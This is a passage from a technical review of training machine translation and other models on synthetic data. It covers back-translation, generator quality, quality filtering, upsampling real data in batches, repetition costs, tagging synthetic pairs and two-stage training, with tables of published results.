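|---|---|
| None (real pairs only) | 28.7 |
| Random | 31.4 |
| Containing an infrequent token | 32.3 |
| Containing a token with high average loss | 32.7 |
| High average loss, in a similar context | 32.9 |

The largest gain over random sampling on a single test set was 1.7 points, and the largest from English to German was 1.2. Selecting by word frequency alone gave more than half of the average gain, so a developer can get much of the benefit just by counting words.

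The method worked when context meant the four tokens on either side of the difficult one. When Fadaee and Monz compared whole sentences instead, the average fell to 26.7, two points below the translator with no synthetic data. A poor selection rule can therefore do more damage than random sampling, even at a ratio of 1:1.

### Synthetic and real data of equal size

Another way to measure the value of synthetic data is to compare it with the same amount of real data. When Fadaee and Monz back-translated half of their real corpus, the synthetic half gave about four fifths of the gain that the human translations gave. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* repeats the comparison with less real data to start from and a second kind of text. The researchers trained a reverse model on 640,000 English–German pairs, then added one of three things to those pairs: the rest of the real corpus, the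 same German sentences with machine-made English, or German news sentences with machine-made English.

They tested the resulting translators on news and on a mixed set held out from the real corpus, which is mainly parliamentary proceedings and web pages. The table shows the gains in BLEU. The gain on news from real pairs is calculated from the percentage they report.

| Data added to 640,000 real pairs | Gain on news | Gain on mixed text |
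|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | about 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Same German sentences, machine-made English | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| German news, machine-made English | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The synthetic version of the corpus gave 83 percent as much gain as the real version on news and 67 percent as much on mixed text. The figure for mixed text may be lower because that test set comes from the same collections as the real pairs, so the human English in those pairs resembles the test inputs more closely than machine-made English does.

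Subject matter made as much difference as who wrote the English. When the test was on news, back-translated news was almost as good as real pairs that were mostly about other things. When the test was on mixed text, back-translated news gave less than half the gain of back-translated sentences from matching collections. In the synthetic-only series above, the gap between real and synthetic data also widened as both grew. A figure such as 83% therefore applies only to one amount of data and one kind of test.

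### How good the generator needs to be

If the generator sets a limit, a better generator should raise it. Sennrich and colleagues tested this by translating the same German sentences into English in three ways and training an English–German translator on each result. Each final score comes from a system that combines four saved versions of a translator.

| Source of the synthetic English | Generator (BLEU) | Final translator, 2014 | Final translator, 2015 |
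|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic data | — | 20.4 | 23.6 |
| Baseline model, greedy search | 22.3 | 23.2 | 26.0 |
| Baseline model, beam search | 25.0 | 23.8 | 26.5 |
| Model trained with synthetic data, beam search | 28.3 | 23.9 | 26.6 |

The best and worst generators are 6 points apart, but the final translators trained on their output differ by only 0.6 to 0.7 points. Data from the worst generator already gave four fifths of the total gain. Raising the generator's score from 22.3 to 25.0 added about half a point to the translator's score, and raising it from 25.0 to 28.3 added only 0.1.

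All three generators had learned from millions of real pairs. When the generator is weak, its quality can matter much more. In Bogoychev and Sennrich's experiments, a 6-point improvement in the Estonian generator improved the final translator by 4.7 points. Bathla and colleagues, who had only 1,000 real pairs, switched from sampling to beam search to generate their synthetic inputs, which raised XCOMET-XXL scores by 5 to 13 points for Odia and 4 to 7 for Swahili.

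A weak generator can still be useful. About a fifth of the reverse models that McNamee and Duh trained scored under 10 on a version of BLEU that counts word pieces. The Malayalam model was one of them, yet back-translation raised the score for Malayalam from 19.0 to 31.7.

McNamee and Duh also improved the reverse models of 13 languages with a round of back-translation, then generated the synthetic data again. The final translators improved in 11 of them, by 2.0 to 4.4 points in several of the languages with the least data and by less in the others. Because the extra round requires training a third model, they recommend it only for languages with fewer than a million real pairs.

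### Choosing better text instead of more

Once the curve flattens, the choice of text matters more than the amount. Bathla and colleagues used 40,000 sentences per language and varied only their source. Scores for translation into Odia ranged from 51.8 to 66.3, a difference of 14.5 points, while doubling the best source to 80,000 sentences added only 1.6 points. For translation into English, adding text from a general web crawl lowered the score from 45.2 with real pairs alone to 41.0.

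The best source was also the one most similar to the test set, so a further experiment separated the effect of quality from that of similarity. It used each of two Odia collections as the source of real pairs and of single-language text, in every combination, and tested on both. The same collection was the better source of single-language text in all eight comparisons. Even on the other collection's test set, it led by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Clean text can therefore help more than text on the right subject.

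Synthetic text that is very different from the test set can cancel the benefit of adding more. Arif (2025), in *The Saturation Point of Backtranslation in High Quality Low-Resource English–Gujarati Machine Translation*, fine-tuned a pretrained translation model on 50,000 real pairs and reached a BLEU score of 43.8. Adding 52,000 back-translated pairs lowered the score to 43.0, and training on the back-translated pairs alone gave 12.0. Arif concludes that back-translation has a saturation point, but the experiment tested only one amount of synthetic data.

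A mismatch in subject matter is at least as likely an explanation. The test sentences came from the same sources as the real pairs, including software menus, while the synthetic pairs came from websites and local news. McNamee and Duh tested on general text and doubled the score for Gujarati, though they translated in the other direction.

Developers can also generate a large set and keep only the best part. Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, tested this on more than 135 million synthetic pairs for translation from English into 19 African languages. Three quality estimation networks, of the same kind as COMET-QE, scored every pair, and the researchers put the scores on a common scale:

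$$z = 0.6745 \cdot \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{MAD}}$$

Here x is the pair's score, and the median is taken from the scores of a set of human translations. MAD is the median distance of those scores from their median, so a typical human translation has a z of 0. They reversed the sign for the one network that gives lower scores to better translations, then averaged the three values.

Training on the 2 million highest-scoring pairs per language beat training on a random 2 million. The gain was 4 to 10 percent on two metrics from the same families as the filters, but only 0.7 percent on the overlap score ChrF++. The smaller figure is more trustworthy, since a model trained on pairs chosen for their high scores on a metric will tend to score well on that metric.

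Filtering helped pairs collected from the web much more than it helped synthetic pairs. A model trained on 1.8 billion tokens of filtered web pairs matched one trained on all 44.9 billion. The synthetic pairs were better to begin with, so filtering had less to remove.

Gritta and colleagues' best synthetic set contained 32.4 billion tokens, all with a z of at least 0.68. On a single metric, only about a quarter of the human translations would pass that threshold if their scores are spread evenly around the median. A larger set of 46.5 billion tokens, which had a lower threshold and included web pairs, did slightly worse. The model trained on the best set narrowly beat the generator that produced the set, by 0.632 to 0.618 on SSA-COMET, though that metric was one of the three used to filter the data.

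Quality filters work only for languages they were trained on. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) tested LaBSE, which scores how similar two sentences in different languages are in meaning, on 24,999 synthetic pairs for Kokborok, a language of northeast India that was not in LaBSE's training data. The researchers read pairs with scores as low as 0.04 to 0.15 and found the translations consistently acceptable, so they kept all the pairs. *Omnilingual MT*, which covers many such languages, combines scores from neural networks with signals that don't depend on a model.

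A third approach is to select sentences before translating them for training. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a compute-intensive generator that produces 128 translations of a sentence and uses quality estimation to choose among them. To decide which sentences to give it, the developers start with 1 million per language pair. They translate each one twice with Gemini 2.5 Flash, once with greedy search and once with sampling, and compare the quality scores. Like the search for difficult words, this directs computation to sentences whose translations are likely to improve. They aim for at most 10,000 synthetic examples per language pair, or 1 percent of the initial sentences.

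## Upsampling real data within training batches

When developers shuffle real and synthetic examples together, each synthetic example they add reduces the share of real ones in the training batches. With upsampling, developers draw each real example more often than each synthetic one, so the synthetic dataset can grow while its share of the batches stays fixed.

### The method

Suppose there are N real examples and M synthetic ones.

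1. Choose an upsampling rate r, the number of times the model should meet each real example for every time it meets each synthetic one.
2. Calculate the real share of the batches from r, N and M.
3. Fill each batch by drawing from the real pool with that probability and from the synthetic pool otherwise.
4. When a pool runs out, reshuffle it and start again. The real pool runs out r times for each pass through the synthetic pool.
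5. Train on the batch as usual, with equal weight on every example.

The formula for step 2 is

$$\text{real share} = \frac{rN}{rN+M}, \qquad p = \frac{M}{rN+M}$$

In the example from *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, which has 5 million real and 10 million synthetic pairs, an upsampling rate of 2 makes the share of real pairs 10/(10 + 10), or one half. A batch of 64 pairs then contains 32 real pairs on average, compared with about 21 under a plain shuffle.

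To reach a real share s, a developer can set the upsampling rate to r = (s/(1−s)) · (M/N), where M/N is the number of synthetic examples per real one. For batches that are half real, r = M/N.

If the total amount of training is fixed, upsampling real data also means the model sees synthetic data less often. In the same example, a plain shuffle over 30 million draws shows the model every pair twice. At an upsampling rate of 2, the model sees each real pair three times and each synthetic pair one and a half times on average.

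Some researchers copy the real data several times before shuffling, which has the same effect for whole-number rates. Others set the real share directly. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), a study of models that find objects in images, draws half of the training examples from a real pool and half from a synthetic pool ten times as large. This is an upsampling rate of 10, and the paper describes both settings as standard practice.

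### Upsampling as a weighted loss

Averaged over many batches, upsampling makes the model minimise

$$\frac{rN\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + M\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{syn}}}{rN+M}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on one kind of data. Multiplying the loss of every real example by r in a plain shuffle gives the same weighted sum, apart from a constant factor. In linear regression, the two methods lead to the same solution.

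Upsampling and loss weighting differ in how noisy each update is. At a ratio of 1:10, a plain batch of 66 examples has about 6 real ones. If the developer weights each of these by 10, real data makes up half of the loss, but that half depends on only 6 examples, compared with 33 if the developer upsamples instead. The advantage of weighting is that each batch holds more synthetic examples, 60 instead of 33.

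Jain and colleagues tested weighted losses on a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative. Their target data was IMDB film reviews, to which they added reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and Goodreads. People wrote all of these reviews, so the experiment measures the effect of mismatched sources, not of machine-generated text. Adding more outside reviews could make the classifier worse when all reviews had equal weight. With the best weight, the error fell as either dataset grew and was lower than with either dataset alone. A developer can find a nearly optimal weight by testing several on real examples held out from training.

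### The best rate in the regression example

The regression example used earlier, with an estimation error V of 0.10 from the real data alone and a squared mismatch Δ of 0.12, shows what the rate does. These numbers are still only an illustration. Suppose there are k synthetic examples for each real one, and the batches have a synthetic share of p = k/(r + k). The error is then

$$\text{error} = \Delta p^2 + V\left((1-p)^2 + \frac{p^2}{k}\right)$$

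The first term is the bias towards the generator. The second is the estimation error, which combines the noise in the real examples with the noise in the synthetic ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate and the error at that rate:

$$r^* = 1 + \frac{k\Delta}{V}, \qquad \text{error}^* = \frac{V(\Delta + V/k)}{V + \Delta + V/k}$$

| Real:synthetic ratio | Error without upsampling | Best rate | Real share at that rate | Error at that rate |
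|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.080 | 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| 1:4 | 0.097 | 5.8 | 0.59 | 0.059 |
| 1:10 | 0.108 | 13 | 0.57 | 0.057 |
| 1:100 | 0.119 | 121 | 0.55 | 0.055 |

With the best rate, the error falls from row to row instead of rising. At 1:10, upsampling cuts the bias from 0.099 to 0.023, but the estimation error rises from 0.009 to 0.034 because the model relies more on a few real examples and fits more of their noise.

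With a tuned rate, adding synthetic data never increases the error in this example, but the error levels off near 0.055. Unlimited synthetic examples would let a model learn the generator's rule exactly. Only the real examples show how that rule differs from the true one, and their number is fixed.

The upsampling rate doesn't have to be exact. At 1:10, halving the best rate raises the error only from 0.057 to 0.063, and doubling it raises the error to 0.062. The best real share also changes little once synthetic data is plentiful, approaching Δ/(Δ + V). This may explain why half-real batches are so common. They are close to optimal when the mismatch and the estimation error are about equal, but not otherwise.

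The lowest error the formula gives is always below V, however large the mismatch. Jain and colleagues derived the same result for estimating an average and connect it to Stein's paradox, the finding that pulling a noisy estimate slightly towards an arbitrary point can improve it. If that point is far from the true value, the best weight on it and the resulting improvement are both tiny.

*Strong Model Collapse* applies this kind of weighting in its own setting and is more pessimistic, finding that the best weight on the synthetic data is close to zero, which means discarding it. The two results can both hold, because the best synthetic share in the regression example also goes to zero as V shrinks. A developer whose real data already determines the answer gains nothing from adding biased data. Shidani and Farghly find a similar all-or-nothing choice for unweighted mixing. Under their bound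 on the error, the best amount of synthetic data is unlimited if the mismatch is smaller than the estimation error from the real data, and none otherwise.

Other theoretical work asks how to weight real data when a model is retrained many times, each time on fresh real data and on output from its predecessor. The simplest case is estimating an average from equal numbers of real and synthetic examples in every round. If w is the weight on the real data, the long-run error, as a fraction of the error from one round of real data alone, is

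$$\frac{w^2 + (1-w)^2}{1-(1-w)^2}$$

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) found that the error is smallest when the weight on real data, w, is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The error at that weight is also 0.618, and each real example counts about 1.6 times as much as each synthetic one. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) found the same weight for regression models large enough to fit their training data exactly, and proved that the best weight on real data is at least one half in all the settings it covers. Both results concern equal amounts of real and synthetic data, so they don't show that half-real batches are necessary when synthetic data is ten times as plentiful.

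### Upsampling with 24 million and 226 million synthetic sentences

*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* compares rates of upsampling the real data for English-to-German translation, with about 5 million real pairs and 24 million synthetic ones. The results depend on how the German-to-English model generated the synthetic English. Models trained on greedy or beam search output improved a lot at higher rates. Those trained on sampled output, or on beam output with added noise, needed no upsampling.

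The researchers think the translator learns little from beam output because it is so easy to fit, so real pairs make better use of the space in a batch. The bias that Graça and colleagues describe would also produce this pattern. Sampled sentences come closer than beam output to the range of sentences people would write, so beam output should bias the translator more and require more real data to correct it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

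The largest English–German run used sampled English for all 226 million German sentences, with an upsampling rate of 16. The resulting model scored 35.0 BLEU on the 2014 news test, ahead of the 33.3 of DeepL, a commercial system. The real share of its batches was $(16 \times 5.18)/(16 \times 5.18 + 226)$, or about 0.27, against 0.02 without upsampling. Fadaee's thesis states that the model needed equal amounts of real and synthetic data in its batches, but that would have taken a rate of about 44. The description does fit the small example of 5 million real and 10 million synthetic pairs, and may have come from it.

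It is less clear why sampled data needed upsampling here but not with 24 million sentences. The paper gives no reason, but the length of training may explain it. The table below multiplies the number of updates in each run by the share of real data in its batches, assuming all batches were the same size.

| Run | Updates | Real share | Updates' worth of real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 30,000 | 1.00 | 30,000 |
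| 24 million synthetic, rate 1 | 100,000 | 0.18 | 18,000 |
| 226 million synthetic, rate 1 (hypothetical) | 250,000 | 0.02 | 5,600 |
| 226 million synthetic, rate 16 | 250,000 | 0.27 | 67,000 |

With a plain shuffle, the translator in the largest run would have trained on less than a fifth as many real pairs, counting repeats, as the real-only translator. With an upsampling rate of 16, it trained on more than twice as many as the real-only translator.

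The regression formula gives a similar result. If 16 was the best rate for 226 million sentences, then Δ is about a third of V, and the best rate for 24 million would be about 2.6. Skipping upsampling would raise the error by about 14 percent with 24 million sentences and by about 31 percent with 226 million. These percentages are rough because BLEU is not a squared error, but they show how upsampling can make little difference at one scale and become worthwhile at another.

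The researchers did tune the upsampling rate at the larger scale. Their entry in the 2018 WMT competition, which human judges ranked first, combined six translators from that tuning. Four had a rate of 16, one had 8 and one had 32, so the real share ranged from 0.15 to 0.42. The researchers don't report a score for the 226 million sentences without upsampling, so it's unclear how much upsampling contributed to the 35.0. The translator trained on 24 million sampled sentences had already scored 34.5 on the same test.

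In a further experiment on English-to-French translation, the researchers added 31 million synthetic pairs to 35.7 million real ones. They did not upsample, and a plain shuffle makes the batches 54 percent real. BLEU rose by 0.9 to 4.0 points on three test sets.

### What repetition costs

In linear regression, drawing an example ten times is the same as giving it ten times the weight. A neural network can also memorise an example that is repeated often, and then it performs worse on new text. The number of times the model is trained on each real example is the real share multiplied by the total number of training examples, divided by N, the number of distinct real examples, so it grows with both the length of training and the real share.

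Research on language model pretraining has measured this drawback most thoroughly. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small, repeated set of text with a large supply of fresh text. In their main experiments, the small set was 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German, and the fresh text was English. Both came from the web, so the experiments test the effects of repeating scarce data, not the faults of synthetic data.

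As training went on, the loss on held-out German fell, then rose sharply if the model had repeated the German too often. The rise began at the same number of repetitions whether they came from a high German share, a small German set or a long run. The best number of repetitions grew with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that when a model repeats its entire training set, about four passes are nearly as good as new data. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the fresh English, which keeps the model learning and so limits overfitting.

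They express the declining value of repetition as an effective amount of data. If the model reads a set R times, the set counts as

$$1 + c\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/c}\right)$$

times its size, where c is a constant estimated from the training runs. As an illustration, with c = 5, four passes are worth 3.3 passes over new text and sixteen are worth 5.8. No number of passes is worth more than 6. Larger models overfitted after fewer repetitions, although they still reached a lower loss than smaller ones before that point.

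*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also found that repetition does less damage when the repeated text is a smaller part of the mixture, especially if the rest covers similar subjects. Its experiments include mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts and are more prone to this kind of overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the damage considerably. The English–German translation models trained on 24 million and 226 million synthetic sentences used a high dropout rate of 0.3, which may have limited the damage from repeating real pairs.

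Repeated text is still worse than new text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) kept the share of Wikipedia text in the mixture fixed and replaced unique articles with repeated ones. Two passes over half as much text raised the loss modestly, but heavier repetition raised it much more.

Trying several upsampling rates in short runs takes little compute, but a short run repeats the real data less often, so it favours a rate that is too high for the full run. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting error by mixing 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best Wikipedia share in a run one sixteenth as long differed by 85 percentage points from the best share in the full run.

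Their remedy is to shrink the scarce dataset by the same factor as the run, so the model trains on each article as many times as it would in full training. The short run then came within 10 percentage points of the right share. The same correction should work for an upsampling rate, since the rate and the real share determine each other.

### Kocmi's result with copied real pairs

*Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* contains the clearest case of harm from upsampling. In the Gujarati–English experiment described earlier, which had 172,000 real pairs and about twenty synthetic pairs for each real one, Kocmi varied the number of copies of the real pairs in the second round of back-translation.

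| Copies of each real pair | Real share of the batches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 0.89 |

The table converts numbers of copies into shares. More copies gave worse translations, and 160 copies, the most tested, gave the worst. Continuing training on real pairs alone drastically damaged a translator that was already fairly good. Kocmi concluded that copying real data to match the amount of synthetic data hurts, in contrast to the results of Edunov and colleagues.

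Kocmi's explanation is overfitting, which is convincing for the extreme case of 160 copies. In one pass through that mixture, the network sees each real pair far more often than the 15 to 20 times that worked best in Sedova and colleagues' pretraining runs. It had also trained on the same pairs in its earlier stages, so it had less left to learn from them.

Overfitting is a less certain explanation when real examples are repeated fewer times. Sennrich and colleagues trained a Turkish–English translator on batches that were half real, repeating each of the 320,000 real pairs about 26 times, and back-translation still improved it. However, they trained the translator from scratch and did not compare this mix with one containing a lower share of real data.

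The regression formula gives a more general reason to avoid high rates when real data is scarce. The best rate, 1 + kΔ/V, depends on the size of the mismatch relative to the estimation error, which is large with only 172,000 pairs. Suppose, for example, that V is ten times Δ and there are twenty synthetic pairs for each real one. The best rate is then 3, with an error of 0.13V, and a plain shuffle is almost as good at 0.14V. Repeating each real pair 20 times raises the error to 0.29V, and repeating it 160 times raises it to 0.79V, because the model then depends so heavily on a few real examples that their noise adds more error than the generator's mistakes do.

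This matches the order of Kocmi's results, but the true values of V and Δ are unknown. The reverse model that generated the Gujarati scored only 13.4 BLEU, so the mismatch can't have been small. Differences in subject matter may also have contributed. If the real pairs resembled the news test set less than the added English did, copying them would have made the training data less like the test set.

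Kocmi's results also conflict less with the larger experiments than they appear to. Edunov and colleagues found that real data needed no upsampling when the synthetic data was generated by sampling and there were about five synthetic pairs for each real one. Real data made up only 27 percent of their largest run. Neither study supports the rule that real data should always fill half of each batch.

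### Sampling rates and loss weights in 2025 and 2026

Bathla and colleagues varied the share of real data while fine-tuning a language model to translate, using 1,000 real pairs and 40,000 single-language sentences per language. They alternated between real and back-translated pairs rather than mixing them within a batch, following each update on real pairs with one, two, four or eight updates on back-translated ones. The last column gives the equivalent upsampling rate for each setting.

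| Synthetic updates per real update | Real share | Upsampling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 5 |

Translation quality rose and then fell as the number of synthetic updates per real update increased. Odia scored best with two synthetic updates, on all five metrics and in both translation directions. Sanskrit scored best with four on seven of the ten measures. Eight updates scored below the best setting on every measure for both languages, and a single update did so on all but one measure. Real data therefore worked best as a sizeable minority of the training.

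For Odia, the default of four synthetic updates was never more than 2.7 points worse than the best setting, which fits the flat optimum in the regression example. Some of the text in the Odia corpus is machine-translated, so this result may understate the value of human translations.

These rates are as high as some that hurt Kocmi's translator, and the real dataset is much smaller. One likely reason they did not do the same harm here is that Bathla and colleagues took their real pairs from the same collection as their main test set, so relying on those pairs did not pull the model towards the wrong subjects. They also started with a pretrained language model and trained only a small set of added parameters, which may limit memorisation. They kept the version that scored best on held-out data, so overfitting later in training would not have spoiled the result.

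*Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* directly tests the claim that more synthetic data doesn't hurt when the real share of each batch is fixed. With half-real batches and only 32 to 512 real images, its object detectors kept improving as the number of synthetic images per real one in the training set increased. The regression formula predicts this, because adding synthetic examples at a fixed share reduces the noise without changing the bias.

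Speech researchers have also kept the share of real data fixed. *Text-Utilization for Encoder-dominated Speech Recognition Models* (2026) trains on roughly equal hours of real and synthetic speech, however much text is available to synthesize. Measuring in hours keeps the ratio from being skewed when one kind of recording is longer than the other.

*An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026) tested several shares of synthetic speech on recordings of air traffic control radio. A mixture with 30 percent synthetic speech gave the fewest errors, and 50 and 70 percent did no better. The paper warns that the larger shares also gave the model less real speech at any given point in training. So the experiment doesn't show whether the synthetic speech did harm or the model needed more time with the real recordings. Giving every mixture the same number of real examples would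 help separate these explanations.

Weighting the loss can avoid this problem, because the model trains on the same examples at every setting. *Bayesian Speech Synthesizers Can Learn from Multiple Teachers* (2025) trained a text-to-speech model on sentences that each had one human recording and six synthetic versions made by other systems. The weights on the seven versions added up to one. The table shows the word error rate under two test conditions, based on the words that a speech recogniser gets wrong in the model's output.

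| Weight on the human recording | Weight on each synthetic version | Error rate, first condition (%) | Error rate, cross-sentence condition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.14 | 2.64 | 5.17 |
| 0.22 | 0.13 | 2.57 | 4.73 |
| 0.28 | 0.12 | 2.78 | 5.47 |
| 0.34 | 0.11 | 2.76 | 5.47 |

The best setting weighted the human recording about 1.7 times as heavily as each synthetic version, and heavier weights made the results worse. Resemblance to the target speaker's voice was highest at the lowest human weight, by a very small margin. The differences in error rate are also small, especially in the first condition, so the exact optimum is uncertain. The six synthetic versions repeat the same sentence in different voices or speaking styles, and this variety may help the model more than a closer match to a single recording.

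## Tagging synthetic data and training on real data last

Upsampling reduces the influence of synthetic data by repeating the real examples, which the model can then memorise. Two other remedies work without repeating any examples. Tagging marks every synthetic example so that the model can treat it differently, and ordering controls when the model sees each kind of data, usually with the real data last.

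### How a tag works

Tagged back-translation adds one step to the usual method.

1. Choose a token that occurs nowhere in the data.
2. Put it at the start of every machine-made source sentence and leave the human-written ones unmarked.
3. Shuffle all the pairs and train as usual.
4. When the translator is in use, give it ordinary sentences without the token.

In the earlier regression example, the true rule was y = 2x, the generator's rule was y = 3x, and a 1:4 mixture of real and synthetic examples taught the model y = 2.8x. If a marker let the model use a separate weight for synthetic examples, it would learn 3 for those and 2 for the real ones, without bias. But the synthetic examples would contribute nothing to the weight for real examples. A translation network can do better because it uses most of its parameters for both kinds of data. It can learn German grammar from every German sentence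 and keep separate only what differs, such as how to process machine-generated English.

Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, came to this method by asking why damaging the output of beam search improves back-translation. Edunov and colleagues had credited the variety that the noise adds. Caswell and colleagues suspected that the noise simply labels a sentence as synthetic, and they tested this in three ways on English-to-German translation:

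- They added noise to the real pairs and used no synthetic data. Even with noise in every source sentence, BLEU on the 2017 news test fell only from 28.1 to 25.6, so the noise destroys little information.
- They trained on synthetic pairs alone, where there is nothing to tell apart. Noise lowered the average score from 31.2 to 30.3.
- They added noise to real and synthetic pairs alike, so that it no longer separated them. The translator scored 32.1, the same as with real pairs alone. Tagging the synthetic pairs raised this to 33.5.

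All three results fit the labelling explanation, but they concern beam output with added noise, not sampled output. Variety may still partly explain why sampled sentences work well.

The table compares the methods in three languages. Each score is an average over several news test sets, except for Romanian, which has one.

| Target language | Real pairs | Synthetic pairs | Real only | Untagged | Noised | Tagged |
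|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 0.6 million | 2.2 million | 28.3 | 32.6 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| German | 5 million | 24 million | 32.1 | 33.1 | 34.7 | 34.8 |
| German | 5 million | 216.5 million | — | — | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| French | 41 million | 39 million | 32.8 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 34.1 |

French has the largest effect and the lowest synthetic share. Adding about as many untagged synthetic pairs as there were real ones lowered the score by 3.6 points, while adding the same pairs with tags raised it by 1.3. A translator with 41 million real pairs has little estimation error left for synthetic data to reduce, so the bias outweighs the benefit. Caswell and colleagues ran each French set-up only once, and they suspected a flaw in their French experiments because Edunov and colleagues had reported higher scores.

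In the run with 216.5 million synthetic pairs, the real pairs were also upsampled to 20 percent of each batch, so the model saw each real pair about 11 times as often as each synthetic pair. Nine times as much synthetic data added 0.6 points. No untagged translator was trained at this size, so the result shows that a tagged model can use data with a real-to-synthetic ratio of 1:43, but not how much the tag contributed.

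For Romanian, tagging beat plain back-translation by 0.4 points on the test set but trailed it by 1.1 on the development set.

Caswell and colleagues tested what the model had learned from the tag by adding it to ordinary test sentences. English-to-German scores fell by 2.9 points on average, and the share of output words copied directly from the source rose from 8.9 percent to 10.7 percent, compared with 11.4 percent in the synthetic training pairs. The model had learned the generator's tendency to copy and limited much of it to tagged input.

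### Natural and translated input

Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020), in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, split the news tests into natural and translated input. They trained Transformers on 5.2 million real English–German pairs or 32.8 million real English–French pairs, and added 25 million back-translated pairs without upsampling. They then repeated the experiment with 150 million back-translated pairs, or 76.6 million for English to French.

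The table shows the average change in BLEU on natural input, compared with a translator trained on real pairs alone.

| Direction | 25 million, untagged | 25 million, tagged | Largest set, untagged | Largest set, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | −3.9 | +0.6 | −3.9 | −0.1 |
| German–English | −1.5 | +0.2 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| English–French | −6.5 | +0.9 | −10.9 | +1.0 |
| French–English | −4.6 | −0.4 | −6.9 | −1.0 |

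At 25 million pairs, tagging removed nearly all of the damage. With the largest sets, tagged translators did slightly worse than translators trained on real pairs alone in three of the four directions. For English and German, the synthetic share had risen from 0.83 to 0.97, and tagging no longer fully made up for it.

BLEU probably exaggerates both the damage from back-translated data and the recovery from tagging it. Edunov and colleagues found that professional translators preferred systems trained with back-translation even on natural input, where BLEU often fell. The references for natural input are translationese, and so are many of the target sentences in the real pairs. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) treats the tag as a rough label for target text originally written in that language. When the tag is left off the input, a model trained with tags writes more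 like the real pairs, which is the style BLEU rewards on natural input. Marie and colleagues used no human raters, so some of the 7-point recovery for English to French may reflect a closer match to the references rather than better translation.

They also simulated a language with little data, using 200,000 real pairs and 1 million synthetic ones. Back-translation, tagged or not, helped on both kinds of input, and they call the tag's effect negligible. On natural input, however, the tag raised their scores by an average of 1.0 to 1.7 points in three of the four directions.

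### One tag or several

*No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes a translation system for about 200 languages. Its training data combines a main collection of sentence pairs with three imperfect secondary sources: pairs that software matched up on the web ("mined" pairs), back-translations from a neural model, and back-translations from older statistical models. The researchers trained the same kind of model with no tags, with one tag shared by all three secondary sources, and with a separate tag for each. The table gives their ChrF++ scores.

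| Tags | From English, all languages | From English, very low-resource | Into English, all languages | Into English, very low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.9 | 54.8 | 48.4 |
| One | 44.0 | 34.2 | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| One per source | 44.2 | 34.0 | 55.9 | 50.9 |

Most of the gain came from having any tag at all. Without tags, the back-translations could make the model worse. For translation from English, the untagged model trained on all the data scored 42.8, while a tagged model trained on the main collection and the mined pairs, with no back-translations, scored 43.8.

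The languages with the least data gained the most from a tag, which conflicts with the negligible effect Marie and colleagues reported. But the two settings are very different. Marie and colleagues trained a small model for each direction, while the multilingual model shares its parameters across all languages and has to separate three sources of noise.

More detailed labels have added little elsewhere. Caswell and colleagues gave the synthetic sentences a different tag for each of ten years of news and found no change. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* also tagged the real pairs, using a classifier that predicted whether their target side was original text. The best version scored 0.2 BLEU higher than ordinary tagged back-translation.

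### Synthetic data first, real data last

Two-stage training needs no marker. The model trains on synthetic data until it stops improving and then continues on real data alone. *Tag-less Back-Translation* tested this with small recurrent networks translating into English from Vietnamese (133,000 real pairs) and German (153,000), using three synthetic pairs for each real one. Each score below comes from averaging the last eight saved versions of the model.

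| Training | Vietnamese–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 22.22 | 20.95 |
| Synthetic pairs only (end of the first stage) | 18.59 | 5.13 |
| Shuffled | 25.28 | 25.87 |
| Shuffled, with tags | 25.05 | 27.75 |
| Synthetic first, real last | 26.83 | 28.83 |

The German reverse model scored only 10.25 BLEU, and a translator trained on its output alone was almost useless. After training on real pairs, that translator beat every other one. The synthetic stage evidently helped the network learn from the real pairs, probably by improving its English, since people had written the English side.

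The last stage of training largely determines the result, so training on real data first and synthetic data last fails. The Vietnamese translator scored 21.19 after training on real pairs, then fell to 18.95 after further training on synthetic ones, close to the score of a model trained without real data.

Two-stage training also kept its lead over tagging at every ratio tested for Vietnamese.

| Real:synthetic ratio | Tagged | Synthetic first, real last |
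|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 22.73 | 26.15 |
| 1:3 | 25.05 | 26.83 |
| 1:5 | 25.47 | 27.14 |

Two features of the experiment favour the two-stage method. The real pairs came from the same translation campaign as the test sentences, while the synthetic pairs came from news, so training on real pairs last also adapted the model to the test's subject matter. Each run ended when its score stopped improving, and the two-stage runs could start improving again when the data changed. At a 1:1 ratio of real to synthetic pairs, the tagged model reached its best score after 85,000 updates and the two-stage model after 130,000.

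Building the vocabulary of word pieces from only the synthetic data, instead of both datasets, lowered the two-stage translators' scores by 1.1 points for Vietnamese and 2.8 for German.

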